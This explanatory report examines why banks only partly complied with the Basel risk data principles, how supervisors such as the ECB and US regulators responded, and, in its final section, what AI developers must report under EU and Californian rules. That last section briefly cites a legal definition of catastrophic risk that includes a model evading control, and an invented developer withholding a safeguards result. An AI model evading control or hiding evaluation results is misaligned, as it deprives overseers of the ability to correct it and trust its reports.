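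Supervisors discussed the 2014 answers with the banks, but the Basel Committee did not ask supervisors to confirm that the ratings were accurate, and some banks may have judged themselves more strictly than others. The Committee's *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) therefore recommended an independent evaluation of banks' compliance in early 2016.

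### What "largely compliant" means

Most ratings in 2022 were 3 or higher. A 3 means that a supervisor thinks only minor work remains. The scale measures how much a bank still has to do, so it doesn't show how wrong the bank's figures might be in the meantime.

Tarn, the invented bank from the previous section, could add its missing customer number in a few minutes. If such gaps were rare, a supervisor could reasonably give Tarn a 3 for completeness, even though the missing number hid a breach of the bank's own lending limit.

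A rating of 3 also doesn't show that a bank can deliver a particular figure by a particular hour. The Senior Supervisors Group came closer to testing this with its timetable for listing the largest exposures. The number of firms that met it is easier to interpret than an average rating of 2.9, because we know what the firms had to produce and how long they had.

On the other hand, a rating below 4 doesn't show that a bank's figures are wrong. At some banks in 2017, the board and senior management had not properly approved the arrangements for risk data, which Principle 1 requires them to do. A bank could miss full compliance for that reason and still add up its exposures correctly. The ratings do show that supervisors found something left to fix at 29 of the 31 banks more than six years after the original deadline, and a lot to fix at some of them.

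### The euro area since 2022

The Basel figures stop at June 2022. In its 2025 review, the ECB described progress on risk data at the euro-area banks it supervises as "slow and insufficient". This is a general judgment, not a count, and it covers many banks that are not G-SIBs, so it can't be added to the table of assessments. But it suggests that the problem persisted three years later and was not confined to the G-SIBs, for which the Committee first wrote the Principles.

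## Why did most banks comply only in part?

Many of the largest banks set up programmes to meet the Principles. The Basel Committee found in 2023 that these programmes were often too narrow, underfunded and a low priority for senior managers. Old computer systems slowed the work, and the banks kept changing during it. The reasons managers accepted this for so long are harder to establish. The three-year deadline was probably too short, but that doesn't explain why so few banks had finished after nine years.

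### From board approval to finished report

Suppose the board of Tarn, the invented bank with a €700m exposure to Orvel, approves a programme in early 2013 to repair its risk data. When managers decide what the programme covers, they might leave the smaller Singapore office until later. That would also leave out the €100m guarantee to Orvel's suppliers, so the group's total would stay wrong however good the other offices' data became. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) found that some of the 25 euro-area banks it covered had similarly left important subsidiaries out of their programmes. Only 11 of the 25 were G-SIBs, according to the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation*, so the January 2016 deadline did not apply to the others.

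Tarn then has to pay for the work. In *BCBS 239*, the consultancy PwC described banks that spread the cost over several financial years because other projects also needed money. Such a programme may have to compete for funds again every year, so a four-year project can lose its budget in the second year.

The projects also depend on each other. New York cannot record Orvel's customer number on the derivatives contract until its system has a field for it, and the group cannot match records automatically until every office uses the number, so a six-month delay in New York delays the whole group. The Basel Committee found that several banks had not fully assessed how complex their projects were or how much the projects depended on one another.

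Somebody also has to be responsible for the missing number. A New York trader can complete the contract without it. The risk department notices the gap weeks later but cannot change the trader's records, and the IT department sees a system working as designed. The ECB traced the weaknesses at the 25 banks mainly to this kind of confusion over who was responsible for data quality. McKinsey's *Living with BCBS 239* reports a 2016 survey of banks in which the most common reason for poor data was too few controls in the front office, where staff make trades and deal with customers.

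Even when staff are careful, a bank's total exposure means little if its Frankfurt office counts a guarantee as an exposure and its Singapore office doesn't. Many of the banks in the ECB's review had no common set of definitions for all their important subsidiaries and types of risk. According to Chen, a researcher at JPMorgan, banks put off defining their data because only experts can say what an old database field means, and their time is expensive. To save money, banks reuse old systems for new kinds of data and often don't update the descriptions. A reorganisation may then remove the last people who knew what the fields meant. Chen did not measure how often this happens, but it would explain why the work gets more expensive the longer a bank waits.

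Until the systems are finished, staff correct the data by hand. An analyst at Tarn can type the missing customer number into a spreadsheet before each monthly report, but the original record stays wrong, so somebody has to make the same correction next month. The Basel Committee warned of "extensive manual workarounds" in December 2013, in a passage that KPMG reproduced in *Managing the data challenge in banking* (2014). More than four years later, the ECB found that banks still did a lot of work in Excel and that many errors arose where staff had moved figures between systems by hand. Some banks depended on data from printed pages and scanned documents.

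The board sees little of this work when it receives the report. The ECB found that banks sometimes mentioned important doubts about their data only in footnotes and commentary. Directors who get a plausible report every month may not see why they should pay for new systems.

A short-notice drill gives banks less time to fix problems in their data. The ECB ran one on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. Not all the banks could deliver group figures quickly, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline.

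### What individual banks changed

For its 2023 report, the Basel Committee asked supervisors for examples of how banks had tackled these problems and published a selection without naming the banks.

One bank set up a central data office under a board member who is ultimately responsible for data quality. Data officers in each business area approve the most important risk data, and new central systems compare their figures every day with those in the source systems. The office reports delays and problems to the board. The bank was still retiring old systems and replacing manual controls when the Committee described it.

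Another bank appointed owners for its data at every stage from entry to report. Anyone unsure what a figure meant could ask its owner, who also had to correct any faults. The chief executive chaired a group that checked progress every month. The Committee reported that data management had improved but gave no measurements. The bank started with its global business and support areas and reached smaller subsidiaries later, so for a time it would have had the same gap as Tarn.

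At another bank, a new team checks risk, treasury and finance data independently of the departments that produce them. Internal auditors still do their own checks. The Committee attributed the team's success to a clear mandate that all sides had agreed to. It did not say how many faults the team found or how quickly the bank corrected them.

One bank had too many data stores. Its subsidiaries and departments had built their own "data lakes", large stores that keep data in its original form, and managed them in different ways. Some of the data was unused, and some was duplicated. The bank listed all the stores, asked what business need each one served, and identified which ones it could close. Local offices faced legal restrictions and lacked money and expertise, but the project greatly reduced duplication.

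The other main examples also combine real changes with unfinished work or practical obstacles:

| What the bank changed | What remained, or made the work difficult |
|---|---|
| Created a group-wide dictionary of data terms, with agreements on who delivers which data | Staff still make some corrections after data leave the source, and review them every month |
| Collected individual transactions from subsidiaries | The technology was expensive, and the definitions had to suit both the group and each subsidiary |
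| Rebuilt its system for reports to supervisors | The work crossed departmental boundaries, and experts were hard to get hold of |
| Introduced common definitions and reduced manual work | Departments had to change how they worked together |
| Added checks to all its main measures of counterparty risk | Staff still have to adjust missing or incorrect data, though software now helps them |
| Wrote rules for handling urgent requests for data | Further improvement depended on an IT upgrade |

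In three of these cases (the data owners, the data lakes and the collection of transactions), the chief executive chaired the monitoring committee. This fits the Committee's view that commitment from the top matters most. But the Committee selected its cases to show how banks overcame problems, and it included no failed programmes. Chief executives may have chaired the monitoring committees in some of those too. The Committee also warned that good governance alone cannot overcome old systems and manual processes.

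### Work that followed a shock

The clearest example of reactive adoption is a bank that mainly collected totals at group level. According to the Basel Committee, recent crises made the bank realise that it needed figures on individual counterparties to be readily available. By then, supervisors had wanted such figures since 2008.

The Committee wrote that recent stress events "compelled" banks to act or plan to act. Several banks started projects to get more detailed data from their subsidiaries, and some redesigned or simplified their procedures.

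The return to manual reporting shows why the detail mattered. A supervisor might ask Tarn for a list of all its loans to companies with Russian owners. If each subsidiary sends headquarters only a total for each industry, software at headquarters cannot produce the list, so staff have to request records from every office and combine them by hand. If the supervisor wants daily updates, staff have to repeat this every day. If a central system held individual transactions, Tarn could sort them by owner, provided somebody had recorded the owner.

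The Committee names the pandemic, Archegos and the war in Ukraine together and doesn't say which repair projects followed which event. It mentions Archegos beside the bank that improved its checks on counterparty risk, but doesn't say that Archegos prompted the improvement. Banks also can't foresee every question a crisis will raise, so a bank that adds a new kind of report after a war begins may be adapting sensibly. But a bank that only then discovers it cannot list its counterparties has neglected a known duty.

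Inspections can also prompt narrow repairs. In the trade-press article *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*, Ambreesh Khanna of Oracle complained that banks were patching the weaknesses American supervisors had identified "instead of fixing the root cause". Oracle sells data systems to banks, so it profits if they decide they need a larger repair. Still, Tarn does what he describes when it adds one missing customer number after an inspection and doesn't look for others.

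Most of this evidence concerns banks that already had compliance programmes. The shocks more often exposed gaps and changed priorities than led banks to start from nothing.

### The banks' own case

Banks argue that the task grew as they worked on it. In McKinsey's survey, banks rated their own compliance lower in 2016 than in 2015, despite heavy investment. Independent checks had uncovered gaps that the banks didn't know about, and many banks had extended their programmes to other reports and business decisions. In the ECB's 2023 consultation, the Belgian group KBC argued that banks should get their financial risk data right first. The ECB let each bank decide the order of work.

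This point is fair where supervisors widened the scope, but weaker where the bank widened it by buying another company, because under the Principles, boards were already supposed to consider the effect on data before any large acquisition.

Banks also complain that the requirements are vague. An unnamed executive at a Swiss bank said in the trade-press article that the supervisors were confused as well. In 2023 the European Banking Federation asked what the ECB meant by a "reasonably short time frame" for repairs. The ECB replied that it depended on the bank's record and on how serious the weakness was and how long it had lasted. It declined to add much more detail because overly exact rules would not suit every bank.

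The ECB's 2018 review found that, in a few cases, reports on credit or interest rate risk took about 60 days, and about 30 days even in a stress test. Vague requirements can't excuse delays this long, because no reasonable reading of "timely" would cover a 30-day wait in a crisis.

The third complaint is that the benefit is hard to show. Fewer than 40% of the banks in McKinsey's survey had estimated the value of their data programmes, and many that had were not yet seeing the benefits. Senior managers had set most of the estimated value as a target, without commitments from the departments that were supposed to achieve it. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), an annual review of euro-area banks, suggests that many banks still focus more on the cost and difficulty of better data than on the benefits.

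Some of the benefit comes from avoiding losses, which no department can record as income. This benefit may still be large. A managing director at one of the Big Four audit firms told the trade press of "a couple of situations" in which accurate data would have materially changed the assessment of whether a bank could survive a crisis. He gave no details, so the claim is hard to check.

### Three years was probably too short

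Stacy Coleman represented the U.S. Federal Reserve in the group that drafted the Principles. She recalled in the same article that she had questioned the deadline and thought five years was more realistic, but that supervisors wanted to push the banks. In 2013, ten banks told the Committee they would be late, and some blamed multi-year IT projects already under way. By 2016, according to McKinsey, supervisors estimated that banks that had started in 2013 would need five to six years on average.

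Coleman was therefore probably right about 2016. But if time had been the main obstacle, most banks should have complied by 2019, and none was compliant at the end of 2018. The average rating then rose by only 0.03 on the four-point scale between 2019 and 2022, according to a PwC calculation cited in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026). Stricter supervision may have hidden some improvement, but ratings should have risen more clearly if banks had only lacked time.

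A stronger version of the argument is that the work never ends. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) describes compliance as a continuous effort because mergers, new products and new technology keep changing the data a bank has to aggregate. If Tarn needs four years to connect a new subsidiary's systems and buys another company every three years, it will always have a subsidiary it hasn't fully connected.

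This explanation fits the record better than the idea that the deadline was just a few years too early. But it doesn't explain why banks underfunded the work. It also doesn't explain why some still lacked clear responsibilities in 2026, since a bank can assign an owner to its customer records without waiting for a new computer system.

### Stopping short was often cheaper

Partial compliance can be a rational choice if penalties are rare. Suppose the last stage of Tarn's programme costs €60m. Managers expect it to save €15m in staff time, and they see a 5% chance that the bank will otherwise pay a €200m penalty. The expected benefit is:

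€15m + 5% × €200m = €25m

On these figures, Tarn saves €35m by leaving the work undone. Finishing it would make financial sense only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 22.5%, or 30% if the managers cannot prove the staff savings and count them as zero.

The calculation changes if they include losses that better data would prevent. A 10% chance of avoiding a €400m loss is worth another €40m, which brings the total to €65m and justifies the project. Managers who cannot estimate that chance may leave out the €40m, and the project then looks unjustified.

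McKinsey found that some banks, especially in Europe, had chosen to be "constantly materially compliant", just short of full compliance. European and Asian G-SIBs expected to cut spending on risk data and technology by about 25%, even though the deadline had passed and almost none of them complied fully. American G-SIBs expected to maintain their budgets, and the surveyed banks considered American regulators the most assertive. In Canada, where regulators pushed harder, banks that were important only nationally kept to the timetable for G-SIBs.

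Supervisors rarely used their strongest measures, so banks risked less by complying only in part. The unnamed Swiss executive said that there needed to be a penalty if poor data made a bank's decisions unreliable. *Failures in Regulator-Led Deinstitutionalization of Questionable Business Practices*, an academic study of a different problem, aggressive banking in Ireland, attributed the regulator's failure partly to its unwillingness to use threats or sanctions, and partly to weak advocacy for change and contradictory signals that obscured its message.

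None of this proves that banks made a deliberate calculation. McKinsey linked the choice to remain "constantly materially compliant" to long, unfinished repair programmes, so some banks may have been describing their current position. It also suggested that American banks might have kept spending because they saw a competitive advantage in good data. The survey recorded expected budgets, and a bank may plan to spend less because it has finished an expensive stage. But a bank that cuts its budget when it is already late has at least decided to give other things priority.

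### Compliance on paper

Banks may also have adopted the visible parts of compliance and left their daily work much as it was. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the offices, policies and procedures outsiders expect because these make them look legitimate. When the formal rules conflict with the work, organisations separate the two, which sociologists call decoupling. People assume in good faith that the procedures work and avoid inspecting them too closely.

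This can happen without anyone lying. Tarn's board can sincerely approve a policy requiring a customer number on every contract. The data office then reports that all subsidiaries have adopted the policy, while traders in New York still leave the field blank because the system allows it.

Several findings fit this account. In 2016 most G-SIBs were concentrating on documentation and selected fixes, while automation had barely started or was due later. Decoupling would also explain why some inspections contradicted banks' documents, and why some banks wrongly believed they were fully compliant. Kutler reports that EY, another consultancy, wrote that many banks had "taken shortcuts where possible".

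Supervisors may have encouraged documentation without meaning to. When banks asked the ECB how to prove results, it said they could provide the deliverables or documents described in its Guide. The ECB also inspects banks on site, but a manager who has to prove progress by a deadline will naturally start with something easy to show.

A bank may also write its policies first because that is a sensible order. For example, it needs to define a customer number before its programmers can build a system that requires one. Distinguishing decoupling from an unfinished project would require checking whether daily work changed afterwards. It did change at some banks, which collected individual transactions, reduced duplicate data and automated manual steps.

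The governance ratings also count against this explanation. Banks that mainly wanted to look compliant would probably have put their committees and responsibilities in order first. Yet the ECB found these unclear at many banks in 2018, and some G-SIBs' governance ratings later fell. Decoupling therefore probably describes some banks well, particularly those that considered themselves finished, but it describes the whole group poorly.

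Cost seems the best general explanation for the years after 2019, because it fits both the thin budgets and the lack of attention from boards. But the evidence is circumstantial, and academic studies that test cost against other explanations for BCBS 239 are hard to find. Chen could compare only average ratings because individual banks' scores are not public. With annual ratings and spending for each bank, a researcher could check whether banks that kept spending eventually complied, whether others cut their budgets after reaching a rating of 3, and whether new policies led to fewer manual corrections.

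## What did supervisors do once the deadline had passed?

Only one of the largest banks met the January 2016 deadline in full. Supervisors mainly responded by examining the others, writing to them and explaining the standard in more detail. They rarely made the delay expensive, although American regulators fined Citigroup twice, partly over its data. The ECB used binding deadlines with daily penalties to speed up banks' work on climate risk, but by February 2026 it had not done the same for risk data.

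### From a letter to a capital add-on

A supervisor who finds a weakness usually starts by telling the bank about it. If the bank is slow to repair it, the supervisor can escalate to measures that leave the bank less choice or cost it more. Frank Elderson (2026), in *Interview with Bloomberg*, listed the ECB's early steps as discussion, then letters without legal force, then letters with it. Elderson is vice-chair of the board that runs the ECB's banking supervision. Together with the measures that the Basel Committee asked supervisors about in 2022, the ladder looks roughly like this:

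| Measure | What the bank has to do | Main cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting or follow-up letter | Respond to the finding and plan a repair | Staff time |
| Independent review | Have somebody outside the responsible department check the work | Fees and staff time |
| Binding decision | Finish the repair by a set date | Legal trouble if it is late |
| Fine or periodic penalty payment | Pay, and still make the repair | The payment, and bad publicity if the authority names the bank |
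| Limit on dividends or business | Keep its profits, or stop expanding | Unhappy shareholders or lost income |
| Capital add-on | Fund more of its business with shareholders' money | An extra cost every year until the supervisor lifts it |

The last measure can cost far more than a fine. Suppose Tarn, the invented bank, has €200bn of risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more), and its supervisor raises its capital requirement by 0.25 percentage points:

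€200bn × 0.25% = €500m

If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points higher than lenders do, the add-on costs Tarn €40m a year. Over 18 months, that adds up to €60m, the cost of the final stage of Tarn's data programme. Managers who ignored a 5% chance of a fine would be more likely to respond to this.

The add-on has less effect on a bank with spare capital. Elderson (2025), in *Resilient banks through effective supervision*, put the average core capital of euro-area banks at 16% of risk-weighted assets. The ECB's requirements and guidance for 2026 came to 11.2%, according to *EZB*, an article in the Austrian business magazine trend. An average bank could therefore absorb Tarn's add-on without raising any money, and would bear a cost only if its managers wanted to keep the same margin above the requirement.

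Supervisors mostly used their milder measures. The Basel Committee found that follow-up letters and independent reviews were common in 2022, but supervisors used capital add-ons and limits on dividends or business "only very rarely", even though several banks had made little progress. It advised supervisors to consider these stronger measures where serious weaknesses had lasted for years.

Supervisors also kept most of their criticism private, partly because supervisory results are confidential. They usually gave a bank its results in a report, a letter or a meeting. Investors and customers who didn't know that a bank was behind could not put pressure on it.

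Supervisors have some good reasons for restraint. They would struggle to defend a fine for breaking the Principles in a country that never wrote them into its rules, and money a bank pays in fines can't be spent on fixing the problem. But by 2022, supervisors had given the letters more than six years to work.

### Inspections and lighter reviews

The Basel Committee reported that supervisors often judged banks by reading the banks' own management reports, and that only some countries used fire drills. A supervisor who read only Tarn's monthly report could find it satisfactory even though the bank's derivatives record still had no customer number.

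A study of a different banking problem suggests that closer examination has longer-lasting effects. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk* (Palligkinis, Jo and Demartis, 2026) compared on-site inspections with targeted reviews, in which supervisors survey many banks from a distance. Using data on large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024, it measured how much money banks had set aside against losses on commercial property loans, and compared changes at examined banks with changes at other banks.

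Banks set aside more money after an inspection and kept doing so. They also set aside more immediately after a targeted review, but that effect soon faded. Setting money aside is much easier than connecting computer systems in three countries, so the study can't show that inspections speed up data repairs, but it does give a reason to doubt that a review without an inspection would have a lasting effect on harder tasks.

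### Citigroup's two rounds of fines

American regulators went much further with Citigroup, one of the largest banks in the United States. On 7 October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main subsidiary, Citibank, $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC ordered Citibank to fix these weaknesses and to get its approval before any significant acquisition. It also reserved the power to restrict Citibank's business further or require changes in senior management and on the board.

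The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, issued its own order on the same day but did not impose a fine. The OCC relied on its general power to act against "unsafe or unsound" banking. Neither regulator was enforcing the Basel Principles themselves.

On 10 July 2024 both regulators penalised the bank again because it had made too little progress, particularly on data quality. The OCC fined it $75 million and the Federal Reserve $60.6 million. The OCC also amended its 2020 order so that Citibank had to show it was putting enough resources into the repairs. The OCC withdrew this amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force.

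The 2024 fines came to about 1% of Citigroup's $12.7 billion profit that year. Fines that small are unlikely to determine how much the bank spends on its data. The limit on acquisitions and the threat to senior managers' jobs probably worried Citigroup more, because they affected its strategy and the people in charge of the repairs.

Even these measures did not bring quick compliance, since the bank was still behind almost four years after the first orders. It might have been further behind without them, but nobody can check, because no similar bank had the same faults and was left alone by regulators. The OCC may have made the December 2025 withdrawal because it concluded that Citibank was now spending enough, or because it had become more lenient.

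### Ten years of explanation in the euro area

The ECB began its review of 25 banks in 2016, published the results in 2018, wrote to banks about risk data in 2019 and issued its Guide in May 2024. Each document clarified what the ECB expected, but none set a general deadline with a penalty for missing it.

In December 2024, the ECB announced a change of emphasis in its priorities for the next three years (ECB, 2024). Where it had already examined a subject closely, it would now focus on whether banks fixed the known weaknesses on time. It said this was especially necessary for risk data.

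Its plan for 2026–28 included targeted reviews of banks' risk data and on-site inspections of banks that needed a closer look or had severe findings, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. PwC Legal expected the reviews, inspections and escalation to continue in 2027 and 2028. This combination is sensible if the property-loan results carry over to data, because supervisors can use the lighter reviews to decide where to send inspectors.

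In February 2026, ten years after the deadline for the first G-SIBs, Bloomberg asked Elderson whether the ECB would now impose periodic penalty payments over risk data. He said that too many banks had progressed too slowly, but that the ECB had other steps to take first and penalty payments were "neither imminent nor excluded". A bank manager could reasonably have concluded that a few more months' delay would not lead to a penalty.

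The ECB took a firmer line in its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November. According to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026), the ECB expects banks to fix weaknesses in risk data and reporting by agreed dates and will take enforcement measures if necessary. Agreed dates can suit a bank's systems better than one date for all banks. But unless the ECB publishes them, outsiders can't tell when a bank has missed one, and the ECB still decides whether a missed date makes enforcement necessary.

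### A backlog of 12,000 measures

A bank that receives a new deadline for its data usually has many other problems to fix. When ECB supervisors identify a weakness, they ask the bank for one or more corrective actions, called measures. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) reports around 12,000 open measures at the end of 2025, an average of about 100 for each bank that the ECB supervises directly. The total covers every subject and severity, so it doesn't show how many measures concern risk data.

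Banks complained that they couldn't tell which measures mattered most, and Elderson agreed that this was "to a certain extent" fair. A manager with 100 open measures may be tempted to start with the easy ones, because correcting ten outdated policy documents closes ten measures, while connecting Singapore's guarantee system to headquarters takes years and closes one.

In 2025 the ECB therefore began to treat findings according to their severity, under what it calls the tiered approach. It grades findings from F1 to F4 and continues to pursue the two most serious grades. For less serious findings, a bank can close the measure itself once it has acted, and no longer has to send documents or wait for a supervisor to check the result. The ECB (2025) presented this as part of a wider effort to match the intensity of supervision to the severity of the risk.

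The backlog has started to shrink. Narring and colleagues reported in August 2026 that in 2025 the ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created, and that the total had fallen by another 600 so far in 2026. On these figures, the number of open measures fell from about 13,200 at the end of 2024 to about 11,400 by August 2026. At the 2025 pace, clearing the list would take ten years, although supervisors will always have some measures open.

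The ECB also announced a one-off "refocusing exercise" for October 2026. Supervisors would review the accumulated measures, considering each one's severity, age, repair progress and importance to the bank's safety, and the likelihood that they would have to intervene again. They could then simplify or stop their follow-up of the less important ones, but banks would still have to make the repairs. The ECB also planned to issue fewer minor measures.

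These reforms make the total harder to interpret. A measure can now leave the list because a supervisor has checked the repair, because the bank has declared it finished, or because the ECB has stopped following it. Only the first gives outsiders much reason to believe that the bank has fixed the problem.

### Better focus or retreat?

The ECB has also issued fewer new measures. Its annual reviews of banks produced about 700 in 2021 and fewer than 400 in 2025, by Elderson's count. New qualitative measures, in which the ECB asks a bank to change how it works instead of holding more capital, fell by about 30% in 2025, according to reporter.gr's *ΕΚΤ*. In 2026 they fell by about another 50%, according to trend, and 78 banks received at least one.

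The ECB attributed the 2025 fall partly to its concentration on the main risks and partly to better follow-up by banks. In *Fireside chat*, Elderson (2026) distinguished simplification, which keeps banks resilient, from deregulation, which weakens them. He said that the ECB was also reviewing nearly a hundred publications of supervisory expectations and good practices, and would retire a significant number. Supervisors have limited staff, so confirming that a bank has updated a minor policy leaves them less time to work on its missing exposures.

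The reforms coincide with a campaign to make European banks more competitive, so critics could call them a retreat under political pressure. The timing doesn't prove this, because the ECB commissioned an outside review of its methods in 2022, before the campaign reached full force. But whatever the motive, the reforms could have serious consequences. In *The quest for supervisory effectiveness*, Hernández de Cos (2026) pointed out that the banks that failed or nearly failed in March 2023 had met their capital requirements. Their main weaknesses were poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models, problems that qualitative measures are supposed to correct.

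The latest figures give some support to both readings. Weaknesses in risk data were among the main targets of the new measures in 2026, and governance accounted for 24% of the measures, up from 17% the year before, which looks like better focus. But the total number of measures halved, so the number of governance measures still fell by roughly 30%.

For risk data, the grade supervisors give a finding affects whether the bank must send evidence that it has fixed the problem. Suppose an inspector finds that Tarn's New York office left the customer number off one derivatives contract, and grades this F2. Tarn can fill in the number and close the measure without sending the ECB any evidence, even if traders keep leaving the field blank on new contracts. The Basel Committee found that banks tended to rate their own compliance too highly, so letting them certify their own fixes is risky.

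If the inspector instead asks why the field can be blank and learns that nobody is responsible for it, the finding might deserve an F3 or F4. The ECB would then supervise Tarn better and with fewer measures, because it would follow one serious problem closely rather than ask Tarn to correct 20 contracts one at a time.

On the evidence so far, "better focus" is the more convincing description of the ECB's approach to risk data, because the ECB has kept the subject among its priorities while cutting elsewhere. But focusing on a severe finding achieves little if the bank can leave it open for years. The best test would be how long severe findings on risk data stay open and what happens to banks that miss the agreed dates, but the totals don't show either of these.

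### Daily penalties for climate risk

The ECB took a different approach to climate and nature-related risks, such as floods that damage the property behind a loan or new environmental rules that make a borrower's business unprofitable. Elderson told Bloomberg that the ECB published its expectations in 2020, had banks assess themselves and draw up plans in 2021, and reviewed their progress in 2022. It then set a final deadline of the end of 2024, with earlier dates for parts of the work.

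By March 2023, each bank had to assess which of these risks were material to its business. Where the ECB judged an assessment inadequate, it issued a formal decision that gave the bank more time. If the bank missed the new date, it faced a periodic penalty payment, which grows with each day of delay. Elderson gave these results in February 2026:

| Stage | Formal decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
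| First (assessment of material risks) | 22 | All but two banks delivered within the extra time |
| Second | 9 | The ECB was still assessing the results |
| Third | 1 | The ECB was still assessing the results |

The ECB was supervising about 110 banks, so roughly four in five needed no formal decision at the first stage. The ECB imposed penalty payments on only two banks. Jones Day's *ECB climate-related enforcement* dates the first disclosed penalty to November 2025 and says the bank had failed to complete its assessment within four months. The penalty came 32 months after the original deadline, so even this procedure was slow.

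A daily penalty works best on a small, well-defined job. Suppose the ECB orders Tarn to match all its New York derivatives records to customers by 1 March, a job that would cost €2m, and sets a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. The penalties would equal the cost of the job after 20 days. But they would take 600 days to equal the cost of the €60m final stage of Tarn's whole programme.

The comparison with risk data is only partly fair, in part because reliable risk data can take much more work. A few specialists can assess which climate risks are material, and the ECB can read the result. To produce reliable risk data, a bank may have to replace systems in dozens of subsidiaries and then keep the new ones working through every merger. 20 of 22 banks completed the climate assessment, but they might not have completed a much larger project under the same threat.

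The climate results also reflect two causes, because the formal decisions gave banks more time as well as the prospect of a penalty. Some of the 20 banks might have delivered with the extra months alone, although extra time had not been enough for risk data.

The comparison is otherwise fair. The ECB supervised the same banks under the same system. Climate risk was a new subject on which banks lacked data and experts, but they had known about the requirements for risk data since 2013. Novelty therefore can't explain why the ECB was quicker to set binding dates for climate risk than for risk data.

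Banks still had work to do after meeting the climate deadline. Bentzien's *EZB/Elderson* reports that in October 2026 Elderson said only 15% of banks' internal capital assessments covered all the climate and nature risks that the banks themselves considered material. A bank uses this assessment to decide how much capital it needs. Most banks had therefore identified risks, as the ECB had ordered, without taking all of them into account in that decision.

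## What must AI developers report, to whom and when?

The ECB could threaten banks with daily penalties because it already had legal power over them. AI developers had no comparable supervisor in 2023, when the US government first told them to report evaluation results. The European Union's reporting rules have applied to them since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's start in January 2027, and Illinois's start in stages in 2027 and 2028.

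Most of the deadlines depend on an event, mainly a model's release. European officials are entitled to a developer's full results, while the American states mostly ask for summaries.

### An American attempt that ended early

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing the largest models, mainly those that needed more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests. The order required these reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no fixed dates for them.

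In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required developers to declare every quarter whether they were training such a model or planned to do so within six months. The department would then have sent them questions, including some about red-team results, and given them 30 days to answer. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so developers' compliance with quarterly federal reporting was never tested. The states later used the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws.

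### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains in detail how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies and may get more requests for information.

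The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that these rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to update the threshold.

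The Code's central document is the Model Report. A developer must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report has to include:

- all evaluation results that are relevant to the model's systemic risks
- the tasks in each test, how the developer scored them, and how it tried to bring out the model's best performance
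- comparisons between versions of the model, between test settings and, where possible, with human performance
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons why none took part

Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, didn't tell its authority that its most dangerous version had no safeguards result. The missing result would be much harder to hide in a Model Report, because Larkfield would have to compare results across versions.

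A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still immediately send an interim report explaining why it finds the risks acceptable, but this need not include the full evaluation results. People could therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence behind the developer's conclusion.

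For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. An update is also due when something seriously undermines the developer's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the developer is changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it, and then five business days to share it with the AI Office. The five days start when the company approves the update internally, so slow approval delays the deadline.

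Incidents have much shorter limits, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

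A developer that doesn't yet have all the facts must record what is missing. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

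### California

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Most duties apply only to large developers, which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

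When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on its website no later than the release. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may include this in its system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model, and doesn't have to send the state a separate copy. The law doesn't allow extra time, but each developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

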